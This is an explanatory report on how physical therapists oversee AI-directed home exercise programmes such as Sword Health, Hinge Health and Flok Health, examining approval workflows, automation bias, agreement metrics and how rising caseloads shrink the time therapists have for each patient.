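# How Physical Therapists Supervise AI-Directed Exercise Programmes, and What High Caseloads Do to Care

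## What is AI-directed physical therapy, and who takes part in it?

AI-directed physical therapy is exercise treatment that patients do at home for musculoskeletal conditions, which are problems of the muscles, bones, joints or spine, such as low back pain or knee osteoarthritis. Software guides each session and proposes or makes changes to the exercises, while a licensed physical therapist (a physiotherapist in the UK and elsewhere) supervises remotely. More than one in three American adults have a musculoskeletal condition, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Virtual Musculoskeletal Solutions* (2024), an independent assessment of eight companies' services.

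Clinics struggle to treat them all. The institute cites a 2022 survey by the American Physical Therapy Association that found 17% of therapist posts in outpatient clinics vacant. Clinic treatment also tends to require several visits a week during working hours, and some patients miss sessions or never start. Software that demonstrates exercises and counts repetitions does work that used to require a therapist in the room, so one therapist can look after more people. A therapist's caseload is the number of patients they have at one time, and how far it can rise before care suffers is a clinical question with considerable financial stakes.

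### What a therapist does in a clinic

Treatment in a clinic starts with the therapist taking the patient's history, including when the pain began, what makes it worse, earlier injuries and operations, other illnesses, and what the patient wants to be able to do again. This is partly to catch red flags, which are symptoms that suggest serious disease and call for referral, such as spreading weakness or loss of bladder control. The therapist then examines the patient, watching them bend and walk, pressing on sore places, moving the joints to feel where they stiffen, having them push against a hand to test strength, and tapping tendons to check reflexes.

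On that basis the therapist prescribes exercises and a dose of each. At later visits the therapist corrects the patient's form and makes the exercises harder as pain and function allow, which the profession calls progression. Treatment may also include massage or stretching by hand, and an assistant may run part of the plan. The therapist discharges the patient when the patient has met the goals or stopped improving.

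A remote programme still includes a patient history, though patients give much of it on a form. It also includes prescribing exercises and progressing them, but software does a large part of the daily work in both. The therapist does not examine or treat the patient by hand. Some programmes still have a formal discharge, while in others it is less clear when care ends.

### Three kinds of service

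The Peterson Health Technology Institute sorts the market by how much a therapist has to do with the patient.

| Kind of service | Who sets and changes the exercises | What the therapist does | Examples in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App alone | Mainly algorithms | Little, once the programme is under way | Dario, Kaia |
| Remote programme guided by a therapist | Therapist and software together | Takes part in intake, plan design, video visits and review of data | Hinge Health, Omada, RecoveryOne, Sword Health, Vori |
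| Clinic care with remote monitoring added | The clinic's therapist | Treats in person and follows home exercise through an app | Limber |

In the third kind, the therapist who examined the patient stays in charge and can bill the insurer for the monitoring. Net Health, which supplies software to rehabilitation clinics, now owns Limber and markets it to them for home exercise and for tracking results (Net Health, 2026). Supervision is hardest to define in the middle row, where a therapist is responsible for a patient they may never meet in person.

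The rows describe programmes better than companies, because one company can offer different versions in different countries. Hinge Health provides therapists to guide its American patients, but since 2024 it has offered an app alone under the same brand in Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and the UK. Hinge Health's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator for 2025, says this version comes "without care team access and support". Kaia has moved the other way. Sword Health (2026) announced in January that it had bought Kaia in a deal valued at $285 million and would replace Kaia's American product with its own.

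### The main providers

Sword Health, founded in 2014, began with joint and muscle pain and has since added women's health and mental health. In a March announcement, its founder, Virgílio Bento, said its "AI Care model" had served over 700,000 people, and the company counted 20% of the Fortune 500 as clients (Sword Health, 2026). Buying Kaia gave it a foothold in Germany, where public reimbursement covers Kaia's app. In August 2026, Hughes (2026) reported an all-cash deal for Sword to acquire Headspace, a wellness company.

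Hinge Health, also founded in 2014, trades on the New York Stock Exchange and provides only joint and muscle care. For 2025 it reported 782,890 members, 2,830 clients and 25 million "contracted lives", people whose employer or health plan has signed up and who can enrol now or soon. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $235.0 million, 52% more than a year earlier, according to finanzen.at's *Hinge Health, A* (2026).

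Omada, founded in 2011, treats several chronic conditions and lists musculoskeletal conditions last, after obesity, diabetes, hypertension and cholesterol (Omada Health, 2026). Its membership across all its programmes passed 1.1 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Benzinga, *Omada Health Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In the previous quarter, the company credited diabetes and hypertension for much of the momentum in enrolment (Omada Health, 2026).

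These counts are not comparable, and none of them shows how many patients each therapist has. Sword's figure is cumulative. Hinge Health defines a member as anyone who has used its platform and whose use it has billed or may bill, so its count includes people who tried a few sessions and stopped. A therapist's workload depends more on active patients, those currently doing sessions, and a company can have far fewer of these than members.

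### One patient's course

The example patient in this section is an imaginary 48-year-old accounts clerk whose lower back has hurt for six months. Her care is based on published descriptions of the Sword and Hinge Health programmes.

She hears of the programme through her employer, by email, letter or a poster at work. The message may be timed to follow her medical care. Hinge Health receives insurance claims and health records that show who has recently seen a doctor about pain or requested a scan or surgery, and it contacts people then because they are more likely to enrol.

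She registers online and fills in a questionnaire. *Older Adult Use and Outcomes in a Digital Musculoskeletal (MSK) Program*, a study of Hinge Health's service, reports that applicants at the time had to be adults in the employer's health plan who had had pain in the low back, knee, shoulder, hip or neck for at least 12 weeks. Reviewers turned away anyone whose answers showed signs of fracture, joint instability, infection, cancer or cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine that can cause loss of bladder and bowel control. Sword's back pain programme, described in *Predicting Pain Response to a Remote Musculoskeletal Care Program*, excluded people with cancer-related back pain, serious neurological signs, or heart or lung problems that prevented 20 minutes of light to moderate exercise. For elbow pain, *Digital Rehabilitation for Elbow Pain Musculoskeletal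 Conditions* also lists as exclusions rapidly worsening weakness or numbness in the arm, and any serious injury that the patient's own physician had not cleared for exercise.

Sword's two lists applied to study entry, and its everyday intake may be looser or stricter. But in all three cases, the first screening relies on what the patient reports. If the clerk does not think to mention that her foot has begun to drag, that screening will miss it.

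How she first meets a therapist depends on the company. In Sword's back pain study, she would choose a therapist and then have a video call, in which the therapist takes more of her history and agrees goals with her. Hinge Health's process is more automated, according to its annual report. An algorithm analyses her answers, enrols her, assigns her to a programme and draws up exercises based on her health history, other illnesses, pain scores and goals. The care team oversees the result, and she can also see a therapist by video.

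Sword's default is three sessions a week for up to 12 weeks. A session in Hinge Health's back programme has three to eight exercises for stretching, strength, balance and mobility, according to *Real-World Effect of a Digitally Delivered Conservative Musculoskeletal Care Program*. A video shows each movement, the patient copies it, and the screen responds as she moves. In the Sword programme that *Digital Care Programs for Chronic Hip Pain* describes, each correct repetition earned one to five stars, depending on how close the patient's range of motion came to the target. The exercise comes with reading material, and Sword adds cognitive behavioural therapy, a psychological treatment for the thoughts and habits that can keep pain going.

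Her results go to an online portal. In *Applying AI to Safely and Effectively Scale Care*, a study of Sword's service, the portal stored correct and incorrect movements, range of motion, sets and repetitions, and the pain and fatigue the patient reported during exercise. Her therapist reviews this data and any messages from her later, when she is not present. This asynchronous review replaces most of what a therapist would learn in person at a clinic. The therapist can then add or remove exercises, change their difficulty or reset the goals.

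Software can propose the same changes. In a mock-up from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, an app moves a patient from level 2 to level 3 because she finished level 2 without pain. Under prior approval, a therapist must accept such a change before it takes effect. Under review by exception, the therapist looks only at the patients or decisions that the software flags. Even therapists who review a recommendation may approve it too readily, because people tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

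The end of treatment is less definite than in a clinic. Sword's studies set a limit of 12 weeks. At Hinge Health, the clerk could finish the chronic pain programme and move to a free prevention programme. The company expects many members to come back because pain recurs, and it considers use over several years one of its sources of growth. To find out whether she got better, researchers usually ask for her pain score again. They often report a pain response rate, the share of patients whose pain fell by at least a set amount, commonly 30%. They should also count adverse events, which include any harm or worsening during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it.

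### What the sensors and the camera record

The older method uses sensors strapped to the body. Each sensor measures acceleration and rotation, which show how one part of the body tilts and moves. Two sensors, one on either side of a joint, give the joint's angle. Hinge Health used to post two to each patient. *Digital Care for Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain* describes patients with back pain wearing one on the lower back and one on the chest. Sword's hip programme placed sensors on the chest, the front of the hip and the shin.

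Hinge Health has since replaced the sensors with the camera in the patient's phone or tablet. Its software tracks over 100 points on the body in three dimensions, including on small parts such as the wrist, and gives feedback on the pace, alignment and depth of a squat. With either sensors or a camera, the software uses joint angles over time to measure range of motion and count repetitions, and it marks a repetition as incorrect when it deviates from the intended movement.

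All of that information is about movement. A camera cannot find a tender spot, feel that a joint is loose or test a reflex. It may also miss mild weakness in a leg, because a patient may manage an exercise without weights but be unable to resist the push of a therapist's hand. On a video call, a therapist can improvise tests, such as asking the patient to walk on her heels to roughly check the muscles that lift the foot, but these only partly replace a physical examination.

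The gap matters because different injuries can produce the same complaint. Adam Bennett, a physician at Northwestern University who advised the Peterson Health Technology Institute, gives the example of pain in the back of the leg, which can come from a pinched nerve in the spine, a torn hamstring or a cyst behind the knee. Treatment should target the spine, the hip or the knee, depending on the cause, but a video of the patient bending stiffly might look similar in all three cases. The institute concludes that people who have complex disorders, need hands-on treatment, are frail or are at risk of falling may still need in-person care.

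Some services that remote care dropped have returned in other forms. Patients in the institute's focus groups missed massage, assisted stretching and electrical nerve stimulation. Hinge Health now offers a wearable nerve stimulator to high-risk members, and in 2025 it launched a network of clinics and specialists for members who need imaging, injections or other in-person care.

### Who does what

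According to Sword Health (2024), clinicians oversee progress and provide "the human touch", while the software guides sessions around the clock "at minimal marginal cost". That low cost explains the business model, since an extra session costs the company almost nothing unless a person has to review it.

The physical therapist holds the licence. In Sword's study of AI and scale, each patient chose a therapist, who was responsible for prescribing, monitoring and adjusting the programme. Every therapist had a doctorate in physical therapy and at least three years' experience. Hinge Health reports that all its therapists also hold this doctorate. An affiliated professional corporation employs or contracts with them, and Hinge Health manages the corporation's non-clinical business.

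Health coaches teach and encourage patients and help them overcome whatever keeps them from exercising. They hold a coaching certificate rather than the clinical licence a therapist holds. In Hinge Health's earlier programme, the patient's assigned contact was a coach, who wrote by text message, email or in the app. A patient can therefore hear from the company every few days but hardly ever from a therapist, so "human contact" in a study may not mean contact with a therapist. Physicians are less directly involved. At Hinge Health they design and manage the programmes and advise members who are considering surgery.

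Hinge Health's care team also uses a generative AI assistant, which drafts messages, gathers data and reviews patient profiles. A therapist may therefore judge a proposed change from a record that software has also put together. The company estimates that its platform used about 97% fewer care-team hours in 2025 than traditional physical therapy would have.

Patients seldom pay for these programmes. Hinge Health's clients are mostly self-insured employers, which pay their workers' medical claims and use an insurer only for administration. These employers save money directly if exercise averts an operation. However, they fund many of these contracts from their wellness budgets, which also cover gym memberships and help with quitting smoking. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, this can give employers more flexibility and may lower what patients pay, but it also separates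 the programme from the medical benefit, which may make it harder to coordinate with the patient's other clinicians. One participant in the institute's focus groups had to take printouts to a pain specialist, who would not otherwise have seen what the remote therapist had done.

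## How does a therapist review what the AI recommends?

Sword Health's *Artificial intelligence to heal our world*, a web page for prospective clients, advertises "human-in-the-loop AI". The phrase means that a person takes part in the software's decisions, but that could mean anything from approving every change to being on call if something goes wrong. Sword has been more specific about one tool, which it piloted from June to November 2022 and then introduced widely. *Applying AI to Safely and Effectively Scale Care to Address Chronic MSK* (Areias, Janela and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool works and what the therapist still does. All nine authors list Sword as an affiliation.

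### From session data to a new exercise plan

Before Sword had the tool, its therapists sorted through the data in the portal themselves. They found it slow to work out which patients needed attention and whose programme needed changing, so the company gave priority to automating that work. Data engineers, computer scientists and therapists built the tool together. A review with it has five steps:

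1. The patient finishes a session. The system uploads the record of her movements, along with her own ratings of pain and fatigue from 0 to 10.
2. A machine learning model takes in this data and generates a recommendation, such as a new exercise or a higher dose of an existing one.
3. The recommendation appears in the therapist's portal with the reasons for it.
4. The therapist accepts or rejects it and makes the final decision.
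5. The updated session goes to the patient's tablet.

When the tool cannot make a recommendation with enough accuracy, the portal notifies the therapist, who decides unaided. The article's main text does not give the accuracy cut-off or how often this happened.

The therapist must approve the AI's recommendations before they take effect, so if the therapist is slow to respond, the patient presumably continues her current exercises, which is usually safe.

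The therapist can check the reasons given in step 3. If the software proposes a harder exercise because the patient completed every repetition, the therapist can see that it may have given too little weight to the patient's pain. But a plausible reason may make the therapist more likely to accept a poor recommendation.

The model learned mainly from earlier decisions by Sword's therapists, using patterns that link session data to what the therapist did next. If therapists usually added a set after two easy sessions, the model will tend to recommend the same. It therefore predicts what a Sword therapist would do, which may differ from what would help the patient most. It can also miss the reason for a decision. For example, a therapist might have held back an exercise because the patient said on a video call that she was about to move house. Without a record of the call, that decision looks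 arbitrary in the data.

Areias and colleagues state that therapists made all final decisions after "critical reasoning and assessment". The workflow called for this, but the study did not test whether it happened each time. The record shows the same "accepted" whether a therapist opens the session data and thinks about the patient or approves the recommendation within seconds. The study also did not measure time savings, which they leave to future research.

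### Why agreement is a weak test

Sword checked the tool's quality by routinely comparing its recommendations with therapists' manual decisions. Areias and colleagues present this as a safeguard against poor recommendations, but they do not report in the main text how often the two agreed, or how often therapists accepted what the tool proposed.

Even a high figure would need careful reading. Suppose a therapist reviews 100 sessions, leaves the programme alone after 80 of them and changes it after 20. Software that always recommended no change would agree with her 80% of the time and be useless. One standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

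κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses each option. In this example both are 0.8, so kappa is zero.

A plain agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally. The patient may lose a few days of progress if the software holds back an exercise that the therapist would have added, but added load that the therapist would have withheld may hurt her.

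The therapist can be wrong too, which is a more basic problem. The model learned from therapists and is checked against them, so any bad habit they share will count as success. If therapists tend to move older patients on to harder exercises too slowly, software that does the same will score well. The therapist and the software also both depend on what the patient has reported. If the clerk from the earlier example has told nobody that her foot has begun to drag, both may conclude that she is ready for harder exercises.

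The comparison is even weaker if therapists saw the recommendation before deciding. Suppose therapists deciding on their own would match the software in 70 of 100 cases. If they see its recommendation first and accept it in half of the other 30, agreement rises to 85% even though the software is no better. Automation bias would have this effect. The term "manual decisions" suggests that Sword's therapists made the comparison decisions without the tool's help, but the article's main text does not specify whether they had already seen its recommendations.

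Retraining could add to the problem. Areias and colleagues write that the algorithm kept adapting and refining its recommendations. If later training treats accepted recommendations as therapist decisions, the model learns partly from its own output, and agreement between therapists and the model can rise without any gain for patients.

In a better test, therapists would record their decisions before seeing the software's recommendations. Other therapists would then judge the cases where the two differed, without knowing which answer came from the software. Researchers would still need to find out whether patients did better. The Sword study found similar pain response rates with and without the tool, but that result covers the whole service, so it cannot show whether individual recommendations were sound.

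### Messages, urgency rankings and assistants that talk to patients

Software now does more than propose exercises. Some of it assists the therapist, while Sword's Phoenix and Hinge Health's Robin are AI assistants that patients talk or write to directly. The companies do not always state whether a person checks the output first, so some answers below are inferences from how the product works.

| What the software produces | Who receives it first | Does a therapist check it before it affects the patient? |
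|---|---|---|
| Proposed exercise change (Sword's 2022–23 tool) | Therapist | Yes |
| Drafted message (Hinge Health's Care Team Assistant) | Care team | Probably, though the company's description does not confirm it |
| Urgency ranking (Sword) | Therapist | Unclear, and the ranking influences whom the therapist looks at |
| Reply during a conversation (Phoenix) | Patient | Almost certainly not |
| Response to a pain flare-up (Robin) | Patient | Apparently not; the therapist receives a summary |

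A therapist who receives a drafted message can send it as it stands, edit it or discard it. A reminder to exercise needs little thought. But if the clerk asks whether she should push through the pain, a draft that tells her to continue is clinical advice and needs the same scrutiny as a change of exercise. Hinge Health describes its assistant as automating "repetitive and straightforward tasks", including message generation. It is unclear from this description whether someone reads every draft before it goes out.

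Urgency rankings are harder to check because they affect what the therapist sees. Sword Health says its software monitors pain, fatigue and movement quality, flags what needs attention and triggers outreach to high-risk patients, while clinicians "make every final call". But if the software wrongly places a patient at the bottom of the list, her therapist may not look at her data for some time, and has no recommendation to reject. On the same page, Sword makes the narrower claim that its AI agents handle enrolment, triage and outreach with human oversight "where it matters most".

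Tomorrow's World Today reports that patients can tell Phoenix how they are feeling, and that it can reply, offer feedback and make adjustments. Because the conversation is live, patients almost certainly get the reply before any human sees it. It is less clear how much Phoenix may change without approval, or whether a therapist reads the conversation afterwards. These questions matter most when a patient mentions a new symptom in passing.

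Hinge Health says in its annual report that its exercise plans evolve with "near real-time feedback" from the camera, pain scores and other information from the member, under the care team's oversight. If the plans change that quickly, a therapist can hardly approve each change beforehand, so "oversight" may mean something closer to review by exception.

Robin was first used for pain flare-ups. At the launch in October, Hinge Health (2025) said that Robin immediately asked about the flare-up, offered the member resources and wrote a summary for her therapist. The patient therefore gets help before the therapist reads anything, which is useful at two in the morning, when she might otherwise get no answer. But Robin's questions also affect what the therapist learns. If Robin asks about the level of pain and not about numbness, the therapist may receive a summary that looks complete but leaves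 out the more important symptom.

Its role has since grown. Hinge Health's *A dedicated care team, just a tap away* describes it as answering questions about exercises and recommending next steps within the care plan. This is close to what Sword's earlier tool did when it recommended a next step, except that the recommendation now goes to the patient.

Hinge Health's job advertisement *Lead Product Manager* lists clinical triage and personalised exercise recommendations among the capabilities that the new manager should bring to Robin. This is evidence of the company's plans, not that either feature is in use. The manager would also run Robin's quality checks, which include test sets with approved answers, human evaluation and "LLM-as-a-judge", in which one language model grades the output of another. These methods can find recurring faults before or after release, but they do not require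 a therapist to review what Robin tells a particular patient.

Hinge Health's job advert *Product Manager, Conversational AI* (2026) describes an assistant that talks to members and passes them to the care team when they need a human. The product manager is expected to make the assistant's guidance clinically sound and to reduce the care team's workload by having automation handle a larger share of members' needs. These aims can conflict, because every case passed to a therapist adds to the workload. A company that escalates too few cases will look efficient until it examines the ones that never reached a therapist.

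Patients should at least know when they are dealing with AI. In *Our approach to AI*, Hinge Health promises to communicate this clearly, as some laws also require. Its principles include testing and monitoring, but no commitment to have a clinician review an answer before the patient receives it.

### One decision under three forms of review

Suppose the clerk is in her fourth week. One of her exercises is the bridge, in which she lies on her back and lifts her hips off the floor. She completes both sets correctly but rates her pain at 5 out of 10, up from 3 at the previous session. The software gives her form more weight than her pain and proposes a third set.

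A patient's pain may have risen because she slept badly or spent the weekend gardening, or because the exercise is irritating her back. Her therapist could learn more by asking where the pain is, how long it lasted and whether it has spread down her leg.

**Prior approval.** The third set waits in the portal until the therapist has reviewed it. She can reject it, message the clerk and leave the exercise at two sets until she hears back. This gives someone the best chance to question the change before the clerk tries it. But the therapist has to spend time on every change for every patient, including the many changes that are harmless. If she accepts nearly everything without looking, the clerk gets the third set anyway, with a therapist's name attached to it.

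In review by exception, the therapist reviews only the proposals the software flags. The outcome depends on the flagging rule, so whoever sets that rule is making a clinical decision in advance for thousands of patients. If the software flags only increases in pain of three points or more, the clerk's two-point rise does not qualify. The third set goes straight into her next session, and her therapist may never know there was a decision to make. A rule that flagged any proposal to raise the load after a rise in pain would have caught it. But stricter rules produce more flags, and if most are trivial, therapists may begin to rush through them.

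**Audit afterwards.** The clerk does the third set. A reviewer later checks a sample of the software's decisions and may conclude that this one was wrong. By then it can be too late to help her, but the company can correct the rule for other patients.

Audits can miss rare mistakes. If the software has raised the load 1,000 times and five of those increases were dangerous, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has about a 77% chance of missing all five. Reviewers would be more efficient if they concentrated on increases that followed a rise in pain and checked a smaller random sample for problems nobody had anticipated.

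A service can combine these methods. It could require prior approval for any increase in load after a rise in pain, let routine progressions through unless they are flagged, and audit some of the unflagged decisions. Auditing only flagged cases would not reveal what the flagging rule had missed.

### Flok Health: treatment without routine approval

In the UK, some NHS patients with back pain already receive treatment from Flok Health, a company founded in 2022, without a therapist approving each step. Its software received Class IIa medical device certification under EU rules in October 2025. *AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (Digital Health, 2025) reports that the certification allows the software to make diagnostic decisions without human supervision. The certification covers the whole course of care, from assessment to discharge, according to *Flok Health's AI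 technology breaks the mould* (McMillan, 2025).

The service looks like a video call, but the physiotherapist on screen appears in recorded footage. Flok Health's *Patient Information* (2025) explains that patients watch videos and answer multiple-choice questions, which determine what they see next. The software has less information than Sword's or Hinge Health's because it does not track movement. Digital Watch's *AI physiotherapy service helps UK patients manage back pain* notes that the service depends on patients following the instructions correctly. Human physiotherapists answer questions but do not give live feedback during the exercises.

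Accounts of the human role at Flok Health vary. The company's app listing has promised patients a "mix of AI and human physiotherapists". DigitalHealth.London's *Flok Health*, from an accelerator programme that supported the company, states that the device "can fully automate clinical decision-making for triage and treatment". In June, The Next Web (2026) reported that Flok could treat and discharge NHS patients "without human oversight". IT Brief UK, which reports that more than 2.4 million NHS patients have access, attributes to the company the more careful phrase "without routine human oversight". The word "routine" matters because Flok employs clinicians and some patients speak to them.

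At Flok, clinicians step in when the software is unsure. Its co-founder, Finn Stevenson, told Mark Gould, writing for the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy before the certification, that over 98.5% of patients had an entirely automated course of care. A clinician called the rest because the software could not make a sufficiently confident decision. Sword's tool had a similar fallback, but its recommendations went to a therapist even when the software was confident. Flok's patients receive the treatment directly in such cases, so a confident mistake can reach them without a clinician seeing it.

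NHS Lothian's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* (2024) reports that software automatically triaged 97% of patients in a 2023 pilot among NHS staff. It accepted 92% of all patients for treatment and sent 5% to another service, such as their GP. The other 3% had a remote appointment with a member of Flok's clinical team, who cleared all but one of them for the programme. That patient needed urgent care elsewhere.

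Flok also contacted the patients whom the software had sent to other services, partly to check that the triage was safe. This retrospective check covered the group in which a missed red flag was least likely, since the software had already referred them elsewhere. To look for missed red flags, Flok would have had to follow up the 92% of patients it accepted. The health board reports that "as far as Flok is aware" the trials missed none. Without systematic follow-up of the accepted patients, that depends heavily on the company hearing about problems in other ways.

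Flok's clinicians do more than handle uncertain cases. Flok Health's *MSK Physiotherapist (Digital/AI)*, a job advertisement from before the certification, lists duties that include carrying out remote assessments, choosing management plans, answering patients' clinical questions and helping to develop the automated pathway. Stevenson told Gould that physiotherapists and doctors were central to the pathway's design. Much of their clinical judgement therefore goes into the questions and the rules that follow from each answer, before a given patient uses the service. If they leave out a question, every patient with the symptom it would have revealed is at risk until somebody notices the omission.

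The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and care services in England, registered Flok in March 2023. Its checks on new providers can include site visits, interviews with managers and a detailed review of how the service will run. But the regulator's page on the company, *Flok Health*, carried a notice that CQC had not yet inspected the service.

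## How many patients does one therapist supervise, and why is the number rising?

A therapist can question a proposed exercise only if she has time to look at it, and her time per patient depends mostly on her caseload. Companies seldom publish caseloads, and the available figures measure different things.

The most precise caseload figures come from Areias and colleagues, who compared Sword patients before and after the company introduced its recommendation tool. Therapists had an average of 57 patients each before the change and 129 after it. Business Insider, drawing on documents and former employees, reported much larger numbers for 2024. It said that 200 to 300 patients counted as a high caseload at Sword early that year, and that the company aimed for 700 by the end of the year. Sword replied that its counts could include inactive patients.

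Other claims give only relative figures, not the number of patients per therapist. Sword Health advertises a 14-fold increase in therapist capacity. In the prospectus for its May 2025 stock market launch, Hinge Health estimated from 2024 data that its platform needed about 95% fewer care-team hours than traditional physical therapy.

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
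| June 2020 to June 2022 | 57 patients per therapist | Patients at any stage of treatment, divided by available therapists | Areias and colleagues, on Sword |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 129 patients per therapist | The same | Areias and colleagues, on Sword |
| Early 2024 | 200 to 300, described as high | Patients per therapist, possibly including inactive ones | Business Insider, on Sword |
| End of 2024 | 700 | A target, possibly including inactive patients | Business Insider, on Sword |
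| 2024 | About 95% fewer hours | Hours of the whole care team, against traditional therapy | Hinge Health |
| 2025 | About 97% fewer hours | The same | Hinge Health |
| Probably 2025 or early 2026 | 14-fold increase | "Therapist capacity", with no stated baseline | Sword Health |

### What the figures count

Areias and colleagues calculated the ratio for each month by dividing the number of patients Sword was supporting by the number of therapists available. They counted patients "regardless of the patient treatment stage", so a new patient who needs a video call and a first set of exercises counts the same as one who is about to finish. The article's main text does not mention any adjustment for part-time work, without which a therapist working 20 hours a week would count as much as one working 40.

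The ratio also varied widely around both averages. The standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average, was 36 for the first figure and 27 for the second. If that reflects differences between months, the ratio was commonly between 21 and 93 in the earlier period and between 102 and 156 in the later one. A therapist in a busy month of the earlier period may therefore have had nearly as many patients as one in a quiet month of the later period.

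The study describes 57 patients per therapist as in line with clinics, where it puts the ratio at 60, citing a 2016 survey. But if 60 clinic patients each come once a week for 40 minutes, their visits can fill a therapist's whole week, while a remote therapist does not have to be present when patients exercise. Remote therapists may therefore have handled some of the rise to 129 in the time that a clinic therapist spends in the room with patients.

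Sword's reply to Business Insider raises a bigger difficulty, because 700 enrolled patients may be far less work than 700 active ones. Hinge Health's figures suggest that the gap can be large. Its *Q4 2025 Earnings Script* (2026) reports that members completed 41 million activity sessions in 2025 and that the company had over 783,000 members at year-end. That is about 52 sessions per member, or one a week, while patients in Sword's study averaged about 2.1 a week. Members who joined late in the year lower Hinge Health's average, but it probably also includes many who hardly exercised.

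Inactive patients still need some attention. They may have stopped because they feel better or because the exercises hurt, and somebody has to find out which. If the therapist leaves this to software or a coach, her caseload looks lighter partly because the work has moved elsewhere.

Hinge Health's 95% estimate is even harder to convert into a caseload because its care team includes therapists, physicians and health coaches. If a coach takes over an hour of a therapist's work, the therapist can take more patients but the team's total hours stay the same. The estimate also depends on which course of traditional therapy is used for comparison and on how it counts members who quit early, since they use little staff time.

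A small difference between these percentages can mean a large difference in staff time per patient. If a traditional course took ten hours of staff time, a 95% reduction would leave 30 minutes per patient. The 97% reduction that the company estimated for 2025 would leave 18 minutes, which is 40% less. Rounding makes the exact drop uncertain, but the same staff hours would cover many more patients.

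A simple count may also leave out some therapists. Sword Health's *Seasonal Intake Women's Health Specialist (Part-time, Bloom, DPT)* (2026), a job advertisement, describes physical therapists who hold the first consultation, then pass the patient to a treating therapist with handoff notes. If Sword divides its patients only by the number of treating therapists, the caseload will be higher than if it includes intake staff. In March, Sword Health (2026) also launched a heart and metabolic health programme in which physical therapists give lifestyle support. A count of musculoskeletal patients would not include the time therapists spend on patients in that programme.

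### The 14-fold claim

Sword Health's *Our Mission* repeats the 14-fold figure and adds "without sacrificing quality". Neither page gives a starting caseload, a period or a definition of capacity. A 14-fold rise from the study's 57 patients per therapist would mean 798, and from 129 it would mean 1,806. The claim could come from dividing the 2024 target of 700 by an earlier caseload of about 50, but that is a guess. Capacity might also mean the number of patients a therapist could handle in theory.

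The claim's date is also uncertain, but it is probably between July 2025 and February 2026. The claim appears on the website of Sword Intelligence, a division that sells Sword's software to other health organisations. Pennic (2025), in *Sword Health Launches New AI Division*, reported its launch in July 2025. The page with the claim lists more than 600,000 members, and by February 2026 Sword was reporting more than 700,000.

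Some of the added capacity may come from the division's software reducing therapists' administrative work, which would be a real gain. But the published comparison covers only a 2.3-fold rise, from 57 to 129 patients per therapist. Even if care held up over that range, that doesn't show it would hold up at 700 or 800.

### How much time each patient gets

The table assumes that a full-time therapist spends all 2,400 minutes of a 40-hour week on patients, with no meetings, training or breaks, so real times would be shorter. It uses the average of 2.09 sessions per patient per week from the later part of Sword's study.

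| Patients per therapist | Minutes per patient per week | Sessions per week | Minutes per session | Minutes per active patient, if half are inactive | Minutes per session, if half are inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 42 | 119 | 20 | 84 | 40 |
| 129 | 19 | 270 | 8.9 | 37 | 18 |
| 300 | 8 | 627 | 3.8 | 16 | 7.7 |
| 700 | 3.4 | 1,463 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

With 129 patients, a therapist could still open the record of every session, compare the patient's pain with last time and write a short message. With 700 patients, all of them active, she would have about a minute and a half for each session. If only half were active, she would have just over three minutes, which might be enough for an uneventful session but not for working out why someone's pain had risen.

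First consultations further reduce the time a therapist has for each session. Sword's programme lasts up to 12 weeks, so a therapist who keeps 700 active patients has to take on about 58 new ones a week. If each new patient gets a 30-minute video call, the calls take 29 hours of a 40-hour week. That leaves 11 hours for about 1,460 sessions, or 27 seconds each. With 57 patients, the calls would take less than two and a half hours a week. Separate intake staff could take these calls, but the company would still need therapists to do it.

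Sword Health's descriptions of its service imply more contact than a therapist with 700 active patients could give. In an undated sales sheet, the company promises that therapists chat with members weekly and adjust each programme two to four times a week on average. A therapist who did nothing else would have 10 to 21 minutes for each adjustment with 57 patients, and 51 to 103 seconds with 700. The sheet may date from when caseloads were lower. If not, software must be doing most of the adjusting, or many of the 700 patients must be inactive.

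A therapist with 700 patients is not necessarily careless, because review by exception does not require her to open every record. If the software flagged one session in ten, she would have 146 to review and about 16 minutes for each, which is about as long as a therapist with 57 patients has for every session. But she would have almost no time to check the unflagged sessions.

### Did Sword reach 700?

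There appears to be no public figure for this, but Sword's session totals allow a rough estimate. *Sword Health*, a profile published by the investment firm Contrary (Kim, 2025), puts the total at over 2.5 million by May 2024. Sword Health (2026) announced in February 2026 that it had passed 10 million. The difference is about 7.5 million sessions in about 21 months, or roughly 82,000 a week. At 2.1 sessions per patient a week, that corresponds to some 39,000 active patients at a time.

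The number of therapists is missing from this calculation. According to Business Insider, Sword had about 75 in October 2024 and dismissed 13 that month, which would have left about 62. If those 62 had looked after every active patient, each would have had about 630. If Sword had hired enough therapists to reach 150, the average would have been about 260. The later session total also includes women's health and mental health, and some of those patients may not have had a physical therapist. A caseload near 700 is therefore plausible, but the session totals are also consistent with much lower caseloads.

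At Hinge Health, it is clearer that caseloads are rising than how large they are. On the company's February earnings call, its chief executive, Daniel Perez, said that it had served 47% more members in 2025 while keeping care-team costs flat, which means that the care-team cost per member fell by about a third. He also said that the average time the team spent supporting members asynchronously had fallen by 28% in one quarter, and gave automated routine messages as a major reason. The 28% figure does not separate time saved on typing from time no longer spent checking on patients.

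Hinge Health planned to keep its team the same size in 2026. It expected an average of 24.4 million people to be eligible for its programmes and assumed that 3.9% would take part, as in 2025, which would give it about 950,000 members, 21% more than the year before. The actual increase may be larger, since the company forecast revenue growth of about 25% for the year but finanzen.at reports growth of 52% for the third quarter. If prices stayed flat, as the company expected, most of the extra revenue must have come from more members or new services. Without extra staff, more members would mean more work for each employee or for the software.

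### Why companies raise caseloads

Musculoskeletal pain affects about 1.71 billion people, and Areias and colleagues argue that the number of trained clinicians has not kept up with demand, which leads to delayed care and burnout. A few minutes of a therapist's attention each week may be considerably better than no treatment. On its page about the 14-fold claim, Sword Health rejects simply hiring more therapists as a solution because it is "not scalable".

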